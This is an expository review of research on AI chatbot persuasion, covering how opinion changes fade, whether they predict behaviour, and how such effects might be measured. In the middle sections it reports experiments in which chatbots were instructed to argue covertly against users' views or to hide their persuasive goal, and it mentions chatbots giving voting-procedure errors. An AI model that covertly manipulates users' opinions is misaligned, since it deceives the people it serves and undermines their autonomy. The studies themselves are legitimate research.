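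Repeating a message may make its effect fade more slowly for a while. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people through five waves. Participants received either one or three messages about climate change, and the study measured effects for up to ten weeks. According to the paper's full title, repetition helped only in the short term.

Unlike these experiments, the 2026 study compared human persuaders with AI on the same topic, scale and dates. AI's lasting effect was 1.5 points larger (interval 0.5 to 2.4), mostly because its initial effect was 5.6 points larger. If both had kept 15 per cent of their initial effect, AI's lasting effect would still have been 0.8 points larger.

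### Decay curves

A decay curve shows how much of a treatment effect remains at each moment after the conversation. Most studies have measured the effect only immediately after the conversation and at one later point, so the shape of the curve between them is unknown.

The simplest guess is that the effect loses the same fraction of its size every month. In symbols,

E(t) = E(0) × e^(−λt),

where t is the time in months, λ is the rate of loss and e is about 2.718. The half-life, the time the effect takes to halve, is 0.693/λ. For a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months,

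λ = ln(12.9/1.9) / 10 = 0.19 per month,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The half-life is then 3.6 months, and after one month 83 per cent of the effect should remain.

The 2025 study found that about 40 per cent of the effect remained after one month. Sampling error in the ten-month estimate can't explain why this is lower than the ten-month result implies. Even if the true effect at ten months were 0.4 points, the bottom of the interval, decay at a constant rate would leave 71 per cent after one month. If everybody had also waited only five months, the figure would still be 50 per cent. An effect that kept 40 per cent of its size every month would be down to about a thousandth of a point after ten months.

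If the two studies describe the same process, the loss must be fast at first and slow later. Several curves have that shape. The effect may consist of two parts, one that disappears within days and another that decays with a half-life of about six months. Or the rate of loss may fall steadily with time, as in the power law

R(t) = 0.40 × t^(−0.43),

where R is the retention ratio and t is at least one month. Or some of the change may be permanent while the rest vanishes. All three can pass through 40 per cent at one month and 15 per cent at ten (1.9 divided by 12.9, before the researchers' rounding to 14), but they differ elsewhere:

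| Assumed curve | 1 month | 2 months | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of loss | 83% | 68% | 38% | 15% | 2% |
| Fast part and slow part | 40% | 36% | 26% | 15% | 5% |
| Power law | 40% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| Permanent core | 40% | 22% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

If the effect has a permanent core, a campaign that persuaded people in January could count on that core at any later election. If the effect instead decays slowly, with a half-life of six months, little would be left after two years. Researchers could distinguish the two curves with survey waves at two and 20 months, but they would need large samples. At two months the curves differ by 14 per cent of the original effect, or about 1.8 points, and detecting a difference that small takes roughly 1,100 completers per group under the earlier sample-size assumptions.

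The average effect can fade quickly and then slowly even if no individual's does. Suppose some people lose the effect within a week and others over a year, each at a constant rate. The average falls quickly until the first group has lost the whole effect, and then falls slowly. Effects can also fade at different rates on different issues. Ruth may drop a new opinion about Arctic drilling within days because nothing in her life reminds her of it, but keep one about the traffic charge because she passes the signs every morning.

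A curve drawn through two studies deserves limited weight. Both recruited UK adults through Prolific and used three-item ratings from 0 to 100, which makes them easier to compare. But the one-month figure is for GPT-4o alone, using a random mix of eight strategies, while the later figure comes from newer models that all used the information strategy. Opinion changes produced by many factual claims could fade more slowly or more quickly. The issues also differed, as did the political events between the first and last waves in 2025 and 2026. If the newer models' effects decay at a constant rate, the two results are compatible and the bend in the curve comes from combining two different experiments.

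Hackenburg and colleagues could use their existing data to narrow down how the effect decays. Their third study followed up after about five months and the first two after about ten, so reporting the share of the effect that remained at each interval would add two later points to the curve from nearly the same design. If the effect decayed at a constant rate, about 38 per cent of it would remain in the third study, compared with between 15 and 26 per cent under the curves that flatten early.

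### Does careful thought make a change last?

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, set out in 1986, is a well-known psychological theory about which opinion changes persist. It starts from how much a person thinks about a message. "Elaboration" means examining the arguments and relating them to what one already knows. When people have the motivation and ability to do this, they take the "central route", and the result depends on the strength of the arguments. When they are tired or uninterested, they take the "peripheral route" and rely on easier signs, such as how expert the speaker seems.

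The model predicts that changes made by the central route will last longer, resist later counterarguments better and influence behaviour more. The reasoning is that a person who has thought an argument through has connected the new opinion to many things she knows, and can reconstruct it from any of them. If Ruth accepts the traffic charge because she has worked out what it would do to her bus journey, taking the bus will remind her why. If she accepts it because the chatbot sounded well informed, she has little to go on once she has forgotten the chatbot. In a 1992 study, Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty found that people who enjoy thinking kept their changed attitudes longer than people who don't.

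In the 2026 experiments, AI's effects on opinion kept at least as large a share of their initial size as the elite debaters' did, which seems to conflict with the theory. AI replied almost instantly, averaging 294 words, while the debaters replied much more slowly, averaging 54. Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that people reading AI's long, rapid messages may have had less opportunity to examine and dispute the claims. If so, the theory implies that AI's effects should have faded faster.

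This is weak evidence against the theory because the human retention ratio is so imprecise. If the human persuaders had kept 30 per cent, twice AI's share, their effect at the last wave would have been 2.2 points, just outside the confidence interval for the measured effect. If they had kept 20 per cent, it would have been 1.5 points, well inside the interval. The data therefore count against a large human advantage in retention, but a modest one remains possible.

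It is also unclear whether people thought less when they talked to AI. They chose when to send their messages, and they exchanged more turns with AI (6.5 on average) than with the coached debaters (4.7). When the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, participants rated its arguments as weaker and reported learning less, by about 12 points on each scale. People who feel they have learned a lot may have been following the arguments closely.

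Other results from the same experiments suggest the peripheral route. Conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, and the accuracy of the claims made little difference. In a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, students who didn't expect a proposal to affect them were persuaded more by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were poor. Participants with no personal interest in a policy may likewise have treated a long list of facts as a sign that the case was strong. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility, but their data fit two other explanations equally well. Each claim may add a little persuasion, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. If the list worked only as a sign, little of the opinion change should last, whereas a person who found a convincing argument might keep the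 change for years.

A direct test would hold the arguments constant and vary how much people think about them. The slowed-down AI comes close because it used the same models and prompts at a different length and speed, but it also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its immediate effect was about 9.7 points. If slower reading doubled the share retained to 30 per cent, the slowed-down AI would overtake the faster version, with a remaining effect of 2.9 points against 1.9. Detecting that one-point difference would take about 3,500 completers per group, and the experiment included only 1,396 slower conversations. Researchers could add a cheaper measure by asking people to list their thoughts right after the chat. If the model is right, people who wrote more thoughts of their own in favour of the policy should keep more of the change, although people who think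 a lot may also differ in other ways.

### Why conspiracy beliefs may have held

The conspiracy study found no loss of the opinion change after two months, while the 2025 policy study found a loss of about 60 per cent after one. Both used OpenAI models from the same period and conversations of roughly similar length. The obvious difference is the subject, which may matter because a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened. If a man believes that the Moon landings were staged because the flag appears to wave, an explanation of why it moved removes one of his reasons, and he can't easily regain that reason by forgetting. Ruth's opinion of the traffic charge depends on many considerations. A chatbot can add to one side, but bus fares and her brother-in-law's arguments will keep adding to the other.

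People's surroundings may explain much of the fading. Parties and newspapers keep supplying arguments against most policies, while few people hear a new argument for a conspiracy theory they believe in a typical week. If so, the effect of debunking should fade faster among people who spend time in communities that share the theory. A change of opinion on an obscure policy that nobody is campaigning against should also last longer than one on a prominent policy.

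Tailoring might also help explain why the change in the conspiracy study lasted, since each participant received answers to the evidence they had given. Personalisation added less than half a point to the immediate effect in the 2025 policy study, but answering someone's own reasons might affect how long a change lasts more than its initial size. Lin and colleagues' results don't support this. Their participants also explained in writing what mattered to them, and the chatbot's instructions included their answers, but most of the effect on candidate preference had gone a month later. However, presidential preference is tied to party loyalty, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring.

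Measurement could also explain part of the difference. People who have written out a conspiracy theory and then told a researcher that they no longer quite believe it may find it easier to recall and repeat that second answer than people who moved three sliders about housing policy. If so, the change in conspiracy beliefs would appear more durable than it is.

*Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, a 2026 preprint by Costello and colleagues, makes a useful comparison possible. Researchers could follow people for several months after conversations in which AI promoted false beliefs or corrected them. If the false beliefs lasted as long as the corrections, the factual subject would explain their persistence better than the truth of the argument. To compare factual beliefs with policy opinions, each participant could discuss one factual claim and one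 policy with the same model for the same length of time, with the order and subjects chosen at random. Both measurements would then come from the same person, so anyone who dropped out would be missing from both.

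## Measuring the effect of weeks of ordinary chatbot use

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. Ruth uses a chatbot for recipes and awkward emails, and might never open it to talk about the traffic charge. If the charge did come up, she could change the subject or close the window. But she uses the chatbot every week, so she could encounter a slant in its answers many times. To measure everyday influence, researchers have to let people use a chatbot as they normally would and track whether their opinions change.

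### Exposure and persuasiveness

A message changes an opinion only if a person receives it and then accepts it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take this distinction from John Zaller and argue that research on AI persuasion has mostly studied acceptance. Survey experiments are designed to ensure that participants receive the message. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the survey moved participants on from the chat after 500 seconds but required them to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, a minimum that people using chatbots at home don't have.

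If a chatbot affects only the people who discuss a topic with it, then

average effect = share of people exposed × average effect on those exposed.

If a conversation moves people by ten points but only one person in 20 has it, the average moves by half a point. The share of people who discuss a single policy with a chatbot may well be that low. Even in a four-week trial of ChatGPT use, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the 981 participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and a few heavy users pulled that average up. At the same rate, eight weeks would give about five hours of conversation. If 1 per cent of it concerned the traffic charge, the average would be three minutes per person, and most people would probably not discuss the charge at all.

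Chen and colleagues estimated that, including the cost of getting people's attention, a campaign would pay $48 to $74 per persuaded voter using chatbots and $100 using traditional methods. They also thought traditional methods were much easier to expand. Chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements in their experiments, but newer chatbots were more persuasive than advertisements in the 2026 benchmark. The cost per voter may therefore have fallen since, although a better model doesn't make people more willing to start a conversation.

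### The eight-week field experiment

Joshua Kalla and colleagues measured both steps together in a field experiment published in November 2026. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups and followed them over eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic arose. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, overtly persuasive conversation.

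The covert chatbot changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the overt conversation changed them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. Kalla and colleagues concluded that survey experiments overstate the risk of AI persuasion.

On ratings with a standard deviation of 25 points, the two effects would be about 0.9 and nine points. The larger one is close to GPT-4o's effect of about ten points in the 2025 UK study. So the field experiment gives no reason to doubt that persuasive conversations, when they happen, have roughly the effect measured in survey experiments.

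Assuming three equal groups, no dropout and a correlation of 0.8 between baseline and later answers, the sample size implies that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the smaller estimate, 0.034 standard deviations, would run from about −0.02 to 0.09. An experiment of this size can therefore rule out a covert effect anywhere near 0.36, but cannot reliably distinguish 0.034 from zero.

Even a shift of 0.034 standard deviations could matter. If ratings follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint, it would move about 1.4 per cent of people from one side to the other, which could decide a close referendum. A shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move about 14 per cent.

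### Rare exposure or weak persuasion

The covert effect is an average over everyone in the group, including people who never mentioned the policy. How well the covert arguments worked therefore depends on how often the topic arose:

| Share of people for whom the topic arose | Implied effect on those people | In points, if the standard deviation is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 standard deviations | 17 |
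| 10% | 0.34 | 8.5 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 0.034 | 0.9 |

If the topic came up in 10 per cent of cases, covert argument would be about as persuasive as the overt conversation, and the average effect would be low only because the topic was rare. That should worry anyone who expects people to consult chatbots about politics more often. If the topic came up in every case, covert argument would hardly work at all, which would be reassuring however often people consulted chatbots about politics.

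Researchers can use conversation logs to find out which case is nearer the truth, by comparing the later opinions of everyone who raised the policy in the covert group with those of everyone who raised it in the unmodified group. The comparison is fair because the two chatbots behave alike until a user first mentions the policy, so the covert instructions can't have influenced who raised it. Counting later mentions would bias the comparison, since a chatbot that argues may put people off the subject or draw them back to it. Reading thousands of logs by hand is slow, but *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), another four-week trial, used one language model to summarise each conversation and a second to sort the summaries by topic.

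Timing may also have widened the gap between the two effects. If the researchers asked about the policy straight after the overt conversation, they measured its effect before it could fade, whereas people had met the covert arguments at various points over eight weeks, so their effect had had time to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Chen and colleagues found that 57 per cent remained after five weeks in an experiment on university tuition for immigrants. If the same shares of the overt effect remained, it would be between 0.14 and 0.21 standard deviations, still at least four times the covert effect. Fading can therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

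The two treatments also differed in openness about persuasion, which probably doesn't make a chatbot more persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, warned some participants that the AI would try to persuade them. The warning weakened the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, with an interval from 6.1 points weaker to 2.5 points stronger. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, found that disclosing persuasive intent made the chatbot less persuasive. In that experiment, the survey platform showed people the chatbot's actual instructions, including one to hide its goal, which is more alarming to read than a general warning.

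Concealment could still weaken an argument, because a chatbot that has to pass as a neutral assistant can't easily spend ten minutes presenting evidence for one side. When *Just the Facts* told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 9.1 in the group that received the warning.

Researchers can separate the effect of hiding persuasion from the effect of how often a topic comes up by choosing a setting where it always does. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) did this with 2,012 frequent e-book readers, who each chose a real book from a catalogue. Some used a chatbot that promoted certain titles with a "Sponsored" label, and others used one instructed to promote them without being noticed. Everyone was there to choose a book, so a difference between those two groups can't be due to how often books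 came up.

Kalla and colleagues are right about a chatbot that waits for users to bring up one economic policy. Multiplying an effect from a survey experiment by the number of chatbot users would badly overstate what such a chatbot does. But the risk isn't necessarily small for a chatbot that introduces the subject itself, or for subjects that people raise constantly, such as their health. An operator could also slant answers on a hundred policies at once, and most users would encounter some of them even if each came up rarely.

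### Whether small effects add up

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, made a similar argument two months earlier. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments but considers this easier than getting their attention in the first place. He expects bottlenecks like this to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future.

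This argument is strong for campaigns, which have to find an audience, but weaker for the companies that run popular chatbots, because they already have one. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users across six leading chatbots in March 2025.

People who worry about such audiences often reply that eight weeks is too short because exposure accumulates. Whether its effects accumulate depends on how they fade. Suppose that a covert argument is as persuasive as the overt conversation, and that the topic is equally likely to come up in any week. An average effect of 0.034 after eight weeks then implies that the topic comes up for about 2.3 per cent of people each week. If every change fades at a constant rate, with 40 per cent left after four weeks, the average effect levels off at about 0.04, because old changes disappear as fast as new ones arrive. If instead 15 per cent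 of each change is permanent, with the rest fading fast enough to leave the same 40 per cent after four weeks, the average effect reaches about 0.09 after a year and keeps rising.

Both calculations assume that a second conversation adds as much as the first, which probably overstates the chatbot's effect. They also show that an eight-week study can hardly distinguish an influence that has nearly peaked from one that will more than double within a year. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to keep the covert chatbot running for longer, or stop it and see how much of the effect remains.

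An average over eight weeks can also miss the week when someone uses a chatbot to decide how to vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He raised every race himself. A panel that ended in August would have recorded only his questions about meals and job applications.

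### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterms now start political conversations with voters by sending text messages from AI agents that can converse with anyone who replies. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the campaign supplies the agent with speeches and other approved material. Convos.ai, one supplier, then scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). Vector Political, a Democratic firm, trained its agents in deep canvassing, the technique of long, sympathetic listening that Broockman and Kalla tested in Miami.

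Most people don't reply to the texts. Vector's 3 million texts led to about 35,000 conversations, or 1.2 per cent. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 1.7 per cent of the recipients had a conversation. These figures fit Simon's point about attention well. But Vector also says that 10 to 20 per cent of people who reply stay for at least an hour, whereas the median conversation in the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues lasted about six minutes. Campaigns can also follow up after the chat. Parsi planned to have volunteers phone people.

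The low reply rate makes these programmes hard to evaluate. If a campaign withheld its texts from a random half of its list and surveyed everyone later, a ten-point effect on the 1.7 per cent who reply would produce an average difference of 0.17 points between the two groups. Under the earlier sample-size assumptions, detecting that difference would require over 120,000 people in each group to complete the survey.

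Randomising after the reply is far cheaper. Once people reply, the agent would randomly assign half of them to a persuasive conversation and half to a neutral one. About 880 completers per group would be enough to detect a lasting effect of two points, and Vector has had many times that number of conversations. The result would apply only to people who reply to such texts, who may be keen supporters or enjoy an argument, but they are also the only people the agent can persuade in conversation.

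Until somebody does this, the 0-to-100 scores are poor evidence of persuasion. The supplier's own system produces them from what people say to the campaign's agent, and there is no control group.

### Slant without a persuader

A chatbot can also shift opinions without being told to. Shu and colleagues (2026) found that AI summaries of historical events influenced readers' opinions even when the summaries came from a basic, neutral question, according to Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026). When the researchers asked for a conservative framing, readers became more conservative on average, but PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* reports that the shift occurred mainly among people who already leaned that way. This kind of slant may therefore strengthen existing opinions more than it changes them. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins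 University told NPR that users may come away more confident without having learned more.

The eight-week experiment provides little evidence about the influence of ordinary chatbot use. Its comparison group used an unmodified chatbot, so any slant such chatbots ordinarily have was present in both groups and cancelled out. The covert modification could therefore have a small effect even if ordinary use has a large one.

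To measure the effect of ordinary chatbot use, researchers need to decide what people would use instead. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin (2026) argues that any estimate of a chatbot's harm depends on this comparison. A mildly slanted chatbot might leave Ruth with a more balanced view of the charge than her brother-in-law would, but a less balanced one than the council's own report would. A panel experiment could ask randomly chosen participants to use a chatbot for public affairs and the rest to keep to their usual sources.

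The slant is not fixed either, since outsiders can influence it. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board who found that chatbots had no information about his race. He arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election reference site, so that the site would list the race. The same question may therefore get a different answer in October than in August, so researchers who follow people for months should save the answers participants receive.

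Chatbots can affect voting without changing anyone's opinions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes an October test of seven chatbots and search tools in which 5.9 per cent of answers about how to vote contained errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline or a required step. The researchers ran part of the test through a programming interface, where Anthropic says some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but their own comparison with the web version gave similar results. A panel that collects only opinion ratings will not detect that a voter missed the registration deadline because of such an error.

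### Panels without random assignment

Most of what people do with chatbots happens outside any experiment, and researchers can simply ask a panel about it. Suppose residents report at every wave how much they use a chatbot and how they rate the traffic charge. A cross-lagged model asks whether use at one wave predicts opinion at the next, given the earlier opinion:

opinion at wave 2 = a × opinion at wave 1 + b × use at wave 1 + error.

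A second equation predicts use from earlier opinion in the same way. If b is positive, heavy users later rate the charge higher than light users who started from the same rating, but this alone does not show that the chatbot raised their ratings.

But the same pattern can appear when chatbots have no effect at all. Imagine that people who like new technology use chatbots more and also favour the charge, which relies on cameras and an app. Each person has a usual level of use and a usual opinion, and drifts around both at random. Let opinions correlate at .6 between waves and opinion and use at .3, whether measured at the same wave or at different ones. With both variables on a standardised scale, the formula for a regression with two predictors gives

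b = (.3 − .6 × .3) / (1 − .3²) = .12/.91 = .13.

This false effect comes from regression to the mean. Among people who all answered 40, the heavy users tend to be enthusiasts who answered lower than they usually would, so their later answers rise. In a panel of 1,000 people, the false effect would be about five times its standard error, and a larger panel would shrink the standard error without removing the bias.

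Ellen Hamaker, Rebecca Kuiper and Raoul Grasman proposed a remedy in *A Critique of the Cross-Lagged Panel Model* (2015). Their random-intercept version uses at least three waves to estimate each person's usual level of each variable, and applies the cross-lagged equations only to departures from that level. The model then tests whether Ruth rates the charge higher than usual after a month in which she used the chatbot more than usual. In the invented panel those departures are unrelated, so b correctly falls to zero.

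This removes the influence of anything about a person that stays the same and keeps having the same effect, such as temperament or a long-held party loyalty, but not the influence of causes that change. If the council publishes a map of the charging zone in May, Ruth may ask the chatbot about it and discuss it with her neighbours. If the neighbours win her over by June, the model's estimate of the chatbot's effect will include her change of opinion.

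The remedy can also discard the effect that researchers are looking for. If a chatbot raised Ruth's rating by five points before the first wave and has kept it there, the five points are part of her usual level, and the model excludes them from the estimated effect. This method is therefore least able to detect the effects of steady exposure over years, the kind of exposure that worries people most. An effect that fades within two weeks will also hardly register if the surveys are three months apart.

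Errors in reported use shrink the estimated effect more once the model removes stable differences between people. Suppose those differences account for 60 per cent of the variation in reported use, real change from wave to wave for 15 per cent and error for 25 per cent. Real change is then only 15 parts in 40 of what remains, so a simple regression on the remaining variation would show an effect at little more than a third of its true size. Usage logs would help, since people are poor at remembering how long they spent on an activity.

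Observational panels are more useful for measuring exposure than for establishing causes. They can record who asks chatbots about politics and when, which researchers need to know to apply any experimental result. Occasionally, they can also support causal claims. If a company replaces its model overnight and the new model's answers lean differently on the issue being studied, users have not chosen the change, so researchers can compare their opinion shifts with those of people who use other chatbots. This works only if the two groups' opinions would have moved in parallel without the change.

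Assigning people to use a chatbot has a drawback too, because people who choose to use one may respond differently. According to its full title, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* found that support from AI was better only for people who chose it, but shifted preferences even for those who did not. An encouragement design lets people choose whether to use the chatbot and randomises who is encouraged to use it. Before an election, for example, researchers could remind a random half of a panel that they can ask a chatbot about their ballot. Suppose 30 per cent of that half ask, compared with 10 per cent of the rest, and the two halves' average ratings of a ballot measure end up one point apart. The estimated effect on the people who asked because of the reminder is then 1/0.2, or five points, provided that the reminder changed nobody's opinion in any other way.

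## When a stated opinion predicts what people do

Most of the studies described so far record only what people say. If Ruth's rating of the traffic charge poorly predicts whether she signs the petition, even a lasting rise in that rating may matter little to the council. Social psychologists have studied the link between stated attitudes and behaviour since the 1930s, and around 1970 many were close to giving up on it.

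### LaPiere's hotels and restaurants

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple and recorded how hotels and restaurants treated them. Prejudice against Chinese people was common, but only one of 251 establishments turned the couple away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to ask each place whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

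LaPiere's 1934 study became the standard example of people saying one thing and doing another, but it had serious flaws. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* cites the objection that whoever answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. The situations also differed, since a desk clerk met two well-dressed people who spoke fluent English and had a white companion, while an owner reading the letter had to imagine a stranger. And because almost every business served the couple and nearly all the replies were refusals, LaPiere could not tell whether the more prejudiced owners were more likely to turn guests away.

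The psychologist Donald Campbell added in 1963 that refusing polite people at the front desk is harder than writing "no" on a form. A mildly prejudiced owner would write "no" but still admit the guests, without contradicting himself. Only an owner who welcomed Chinese guests by letter and refused them in person would be inconsistent. Likewise, signing a petition by name is harder than moving a slider to 53. If Ruth moves the slider but doesn't sign, she may just support the charge mildly.

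Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that most readers have misunderstood LaPiere. He thought of an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and he was criticising the use of questionnaires to measure it. On that reading, his study is a warning to survey researchers and does not settle whether attitudes guide behaviour.

### Wicker's sceptical review

Better-designed studies also gave discouraging results. In 1937 Stephen Corey measured students' attitudes to cheating and then let them mark their own tests. Their attitudes had virtually no correlation with how much they cheated. By the late 1960s at least 45 studies had compared stated attitudes with observed behaviour. Allan Wicker reviewed this literature in 1969 and found that the correlations were "rarely above .30" and often near zero. He doubted that people had stable attitudes that influenced both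 their words and their actions.

A correlation of .30 is weak but still useful. Suppose half the residents support the charge and half of all residents sign the petition. Then 65 per cent of supporters sign, as do 35 per cent of opponents. Knowing who the supporters were would help a campaigner, but their ratings could not replace a record of who signed.

Herbert Kelman objected that Wicker had concentrated on experiments and neglected surveys, where the evidence for consistency between attitudes and behaviour was much stronger. Other psychologists suspected that people were hiding their real attitudes, so they tried disguised questions and physiological measures such as sweating palms. According to Ajzen and colleagues, undisguised questions predicted behaviour better in the few studies that made the comparison.

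### The correspondence principle

The lasting explanation was that researchers had been asking the wrong question. For instance, they measured a student's general attitude to Black Americans and then saw whether the student agreed to be photographed with a Black person of the opposite sex. Many other things affect that decision, including shyness and what the student's parents would say.

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, described every behavior by four elements: its action, target, setting and time. Under their correspondence principle, which Ajzen later called compatibility, an attitude predicts a behavior well when the question used to measure the attitude matches the behavior on these elements. In the studies they reviewed, attitudes and behavior were strongly related only when at least the action and the target matched.

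A study that Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard published in 1979 shows how this works. They asked 244 women about contraception and found out two years later whether they had used the pill. Each step in the wording brought the question closer to the act:

| Attitude measured | Correlation with using the pill over the next two years |
|---|---|
| Birth control | .08 |
| Birth control pills | .32 |
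| Using birth control pills | .53 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | .57 |

Specifying the action accounts for most of the improvement over the question about pills, and adding the time changes little. Stephen Kraus later combined eight studies that varied only how well the question matched the act. Attitudes to the behaviour itself correlated at .54 with what people did, and general attitudes at .13. In the petition example, a correlation of .54 would mean that 77 per cent of supporters and 23 per cent of opponents signed, while a correlation of .13 would mean that 56.5 per cent of supporters and 43.5 per cent of opponents did.

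Ruth's 0–100 rating is about a policy rather than an action, so it should be a poor predictor of whether she signs the petition. It would be better to ask her how good or bad an idea it would be for her to sign the petition at the library this month. But a researcher who wants to know about petitions, donations and votes would need a separate question for each, and a question about signing may prompt people to sign, especially if they have just heard the case for the charge.

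Researchers can also match a general opinion to behaviour by measuring many acts instead of one. In 1974 Fishbein and Ajzen asked people about their attitudes to religion and about 100 religious behaviours. The attitudes were mostly poor predictors of any single behaviour, but correlated at .61 to .71 with the total. If an attitude correlates at r with each of k acts, and any two acts correlate at q, its correlation with their total is

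r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × q).

With r = .15, q = .05 and 100 acts, this comes to .61. The accidents that decide whether someone goes to church on a particular Sunday mostly cancel out over many acts, as errors do when researchers average many survey questions. A panel that records only whether Ruth signed one petition may therefore miss a change that would show across a dozen small acts.

### Which opinions predict best

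Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of .38 between attitudes and later behaviour. That is well above what Wicker's review suggested, but part of the difference comes from how researchers measured behaviour. Correlations were higher in studies where people reported their own behaviour, and people who want to look consistent can adjust their reports to fit their attitudes.

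The correlation also depends on how hard the act is and how much social pressure there is to do it. Wallace, Paulson, Lord and colleagues (2005), in *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, found a correlation of .41 for a behaviour of average difficulty under average social pressure, and .30 when both were one standard deviation higher. Many people who favour a hard act never manage it, and people do what everyone expects of them whatever they think.

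Kraus and others also found that attitudes vary in how well they predict behaviour. In a 1977 experiment by Dennis Regan and Russell Fazio, some participants worked on examples of five types of puzzle, while others saw a description and examples that were already solved. Everyone rated how interesting each type was and then had 15 minutes to play with whichever they liked. Ratings correlated with choices at just over .5 among people who had tried the puzzles and at about .2 among those who had not. In the same paper, Regan and Fazio studied new students during a housing shortage at their university. Students' attitudes correlated with what they did about the shortage at .42 among those directly affected and at .04 among the rest.

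These results apply to chatbots because a conversation gives people second-hand information. Ruth has never driven in a city with a traffic charge. If opinions need direct experience to predict behavior well, then until the charge begins, her new opinion will be a weak predictor of what she does.

Glasman and Albarracín's (2006) *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* is the closest comparison with AI persuasion because it included only studies in which people formed an attitude to something new. Across 128 experimental conditions, with 4,598 participants in total, the average correlation between attitudes and behaviour was .51. Attitudes predicted behaviour better when people gave similar answers on two occasions (stability) and when the attitudes came to mind quickly (accessibility).

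The evidence for direct experience and confidence was less clear. Correlations between attitudes and behavior were lower in conditions with direct experience than in those without it (.41 against .52). The studies with direct experience tended to use puzzles and other unimportant subjects, where people encounter good and bad features together. Direct experience showed an advantage only when Glasman and Albarracín adjusted for such differences or compared conditions within the same report. Confidence made a significant difference only in comparisons within reports, and that difference was not significant in a more exact version of the analysis. Where confidence helped, it seemed to do so by making attitudes more stable.

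The finding that stable opinions predict behaviour better is partly true almost by definition. If Ruth rates the charge at 53 in March and 40 in May, her March answer can't be a good guide to what she does in May. Random error in the ratings has the same effect. Stability is still useful because a panel measures it anyway. A review by Conner and Norman (2025), *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, describes a study in which intentions correlated with behaviour at .60 among people with relatively stable intentions and .27 among the others.

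A finding by Glasman and Albarracín suggests that AI conversations could produce opinions that people act on, at least for a while. Attitudes predicted behaviour better after one-sided information (.55) than after two-sided information (.43), apparently because people who reconsidered had only one kind of argument to draw on. A persuasive chatbot typically argues one side. But no experiment in the analysis waited more than about two weeks before measuring behaviour, and only one took place outside the laboratory. Over three months Ruth will hear opposing arguments from her brother-in-law, so the advantage may not last.

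Asking people for their opinion repeatedly, as a panel does, can make that opinion a better predictor of what they do. In a 1982 experiment by Fazio and colleagues, people's attitudes to puzzles correlated with their choices at .48 if they had stated those attitudes three times, compared with .30 if they had stated them once. With about 40 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Across all the studies Glasman and Albarracín analyzed, however, correlations were higher when people had stated their attitudes repeatedly, though the link weakened after adjustment for other features. People who have rated the charge at four waves may therefore act on their opinions more reliably than people who were never asked.

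### Whether changing an opinion changes the act

All these correlations compare people who hold different opinions. A persuasion experiment also raises the question of whether changing someone's opinion changes how they act. It may not, even when opinions and actions are correlated, because the two often have a common cause.

Suppose half the residents ride the bus and half drive. Among bus riders, 80 per cent support the charge and 60 per cent sign the petition; among drivers, 20 per cent support it and 10 per cent sign. Within each group, supporters are no more likely to sign than opponents. Across the whole city, however, 50 per cent of supporters sign, compared with 20 per cent of opponents, because most supporters ride the bus. Yet a chatbot that persuaded every driver to support the charge would add no signatures. Sheeran and Webb (2016) make the general point in *The Intention-Behavior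 Gap* that how well a variable predicts behaviour does not indicate how much behaviour will change when someone alters that variable.

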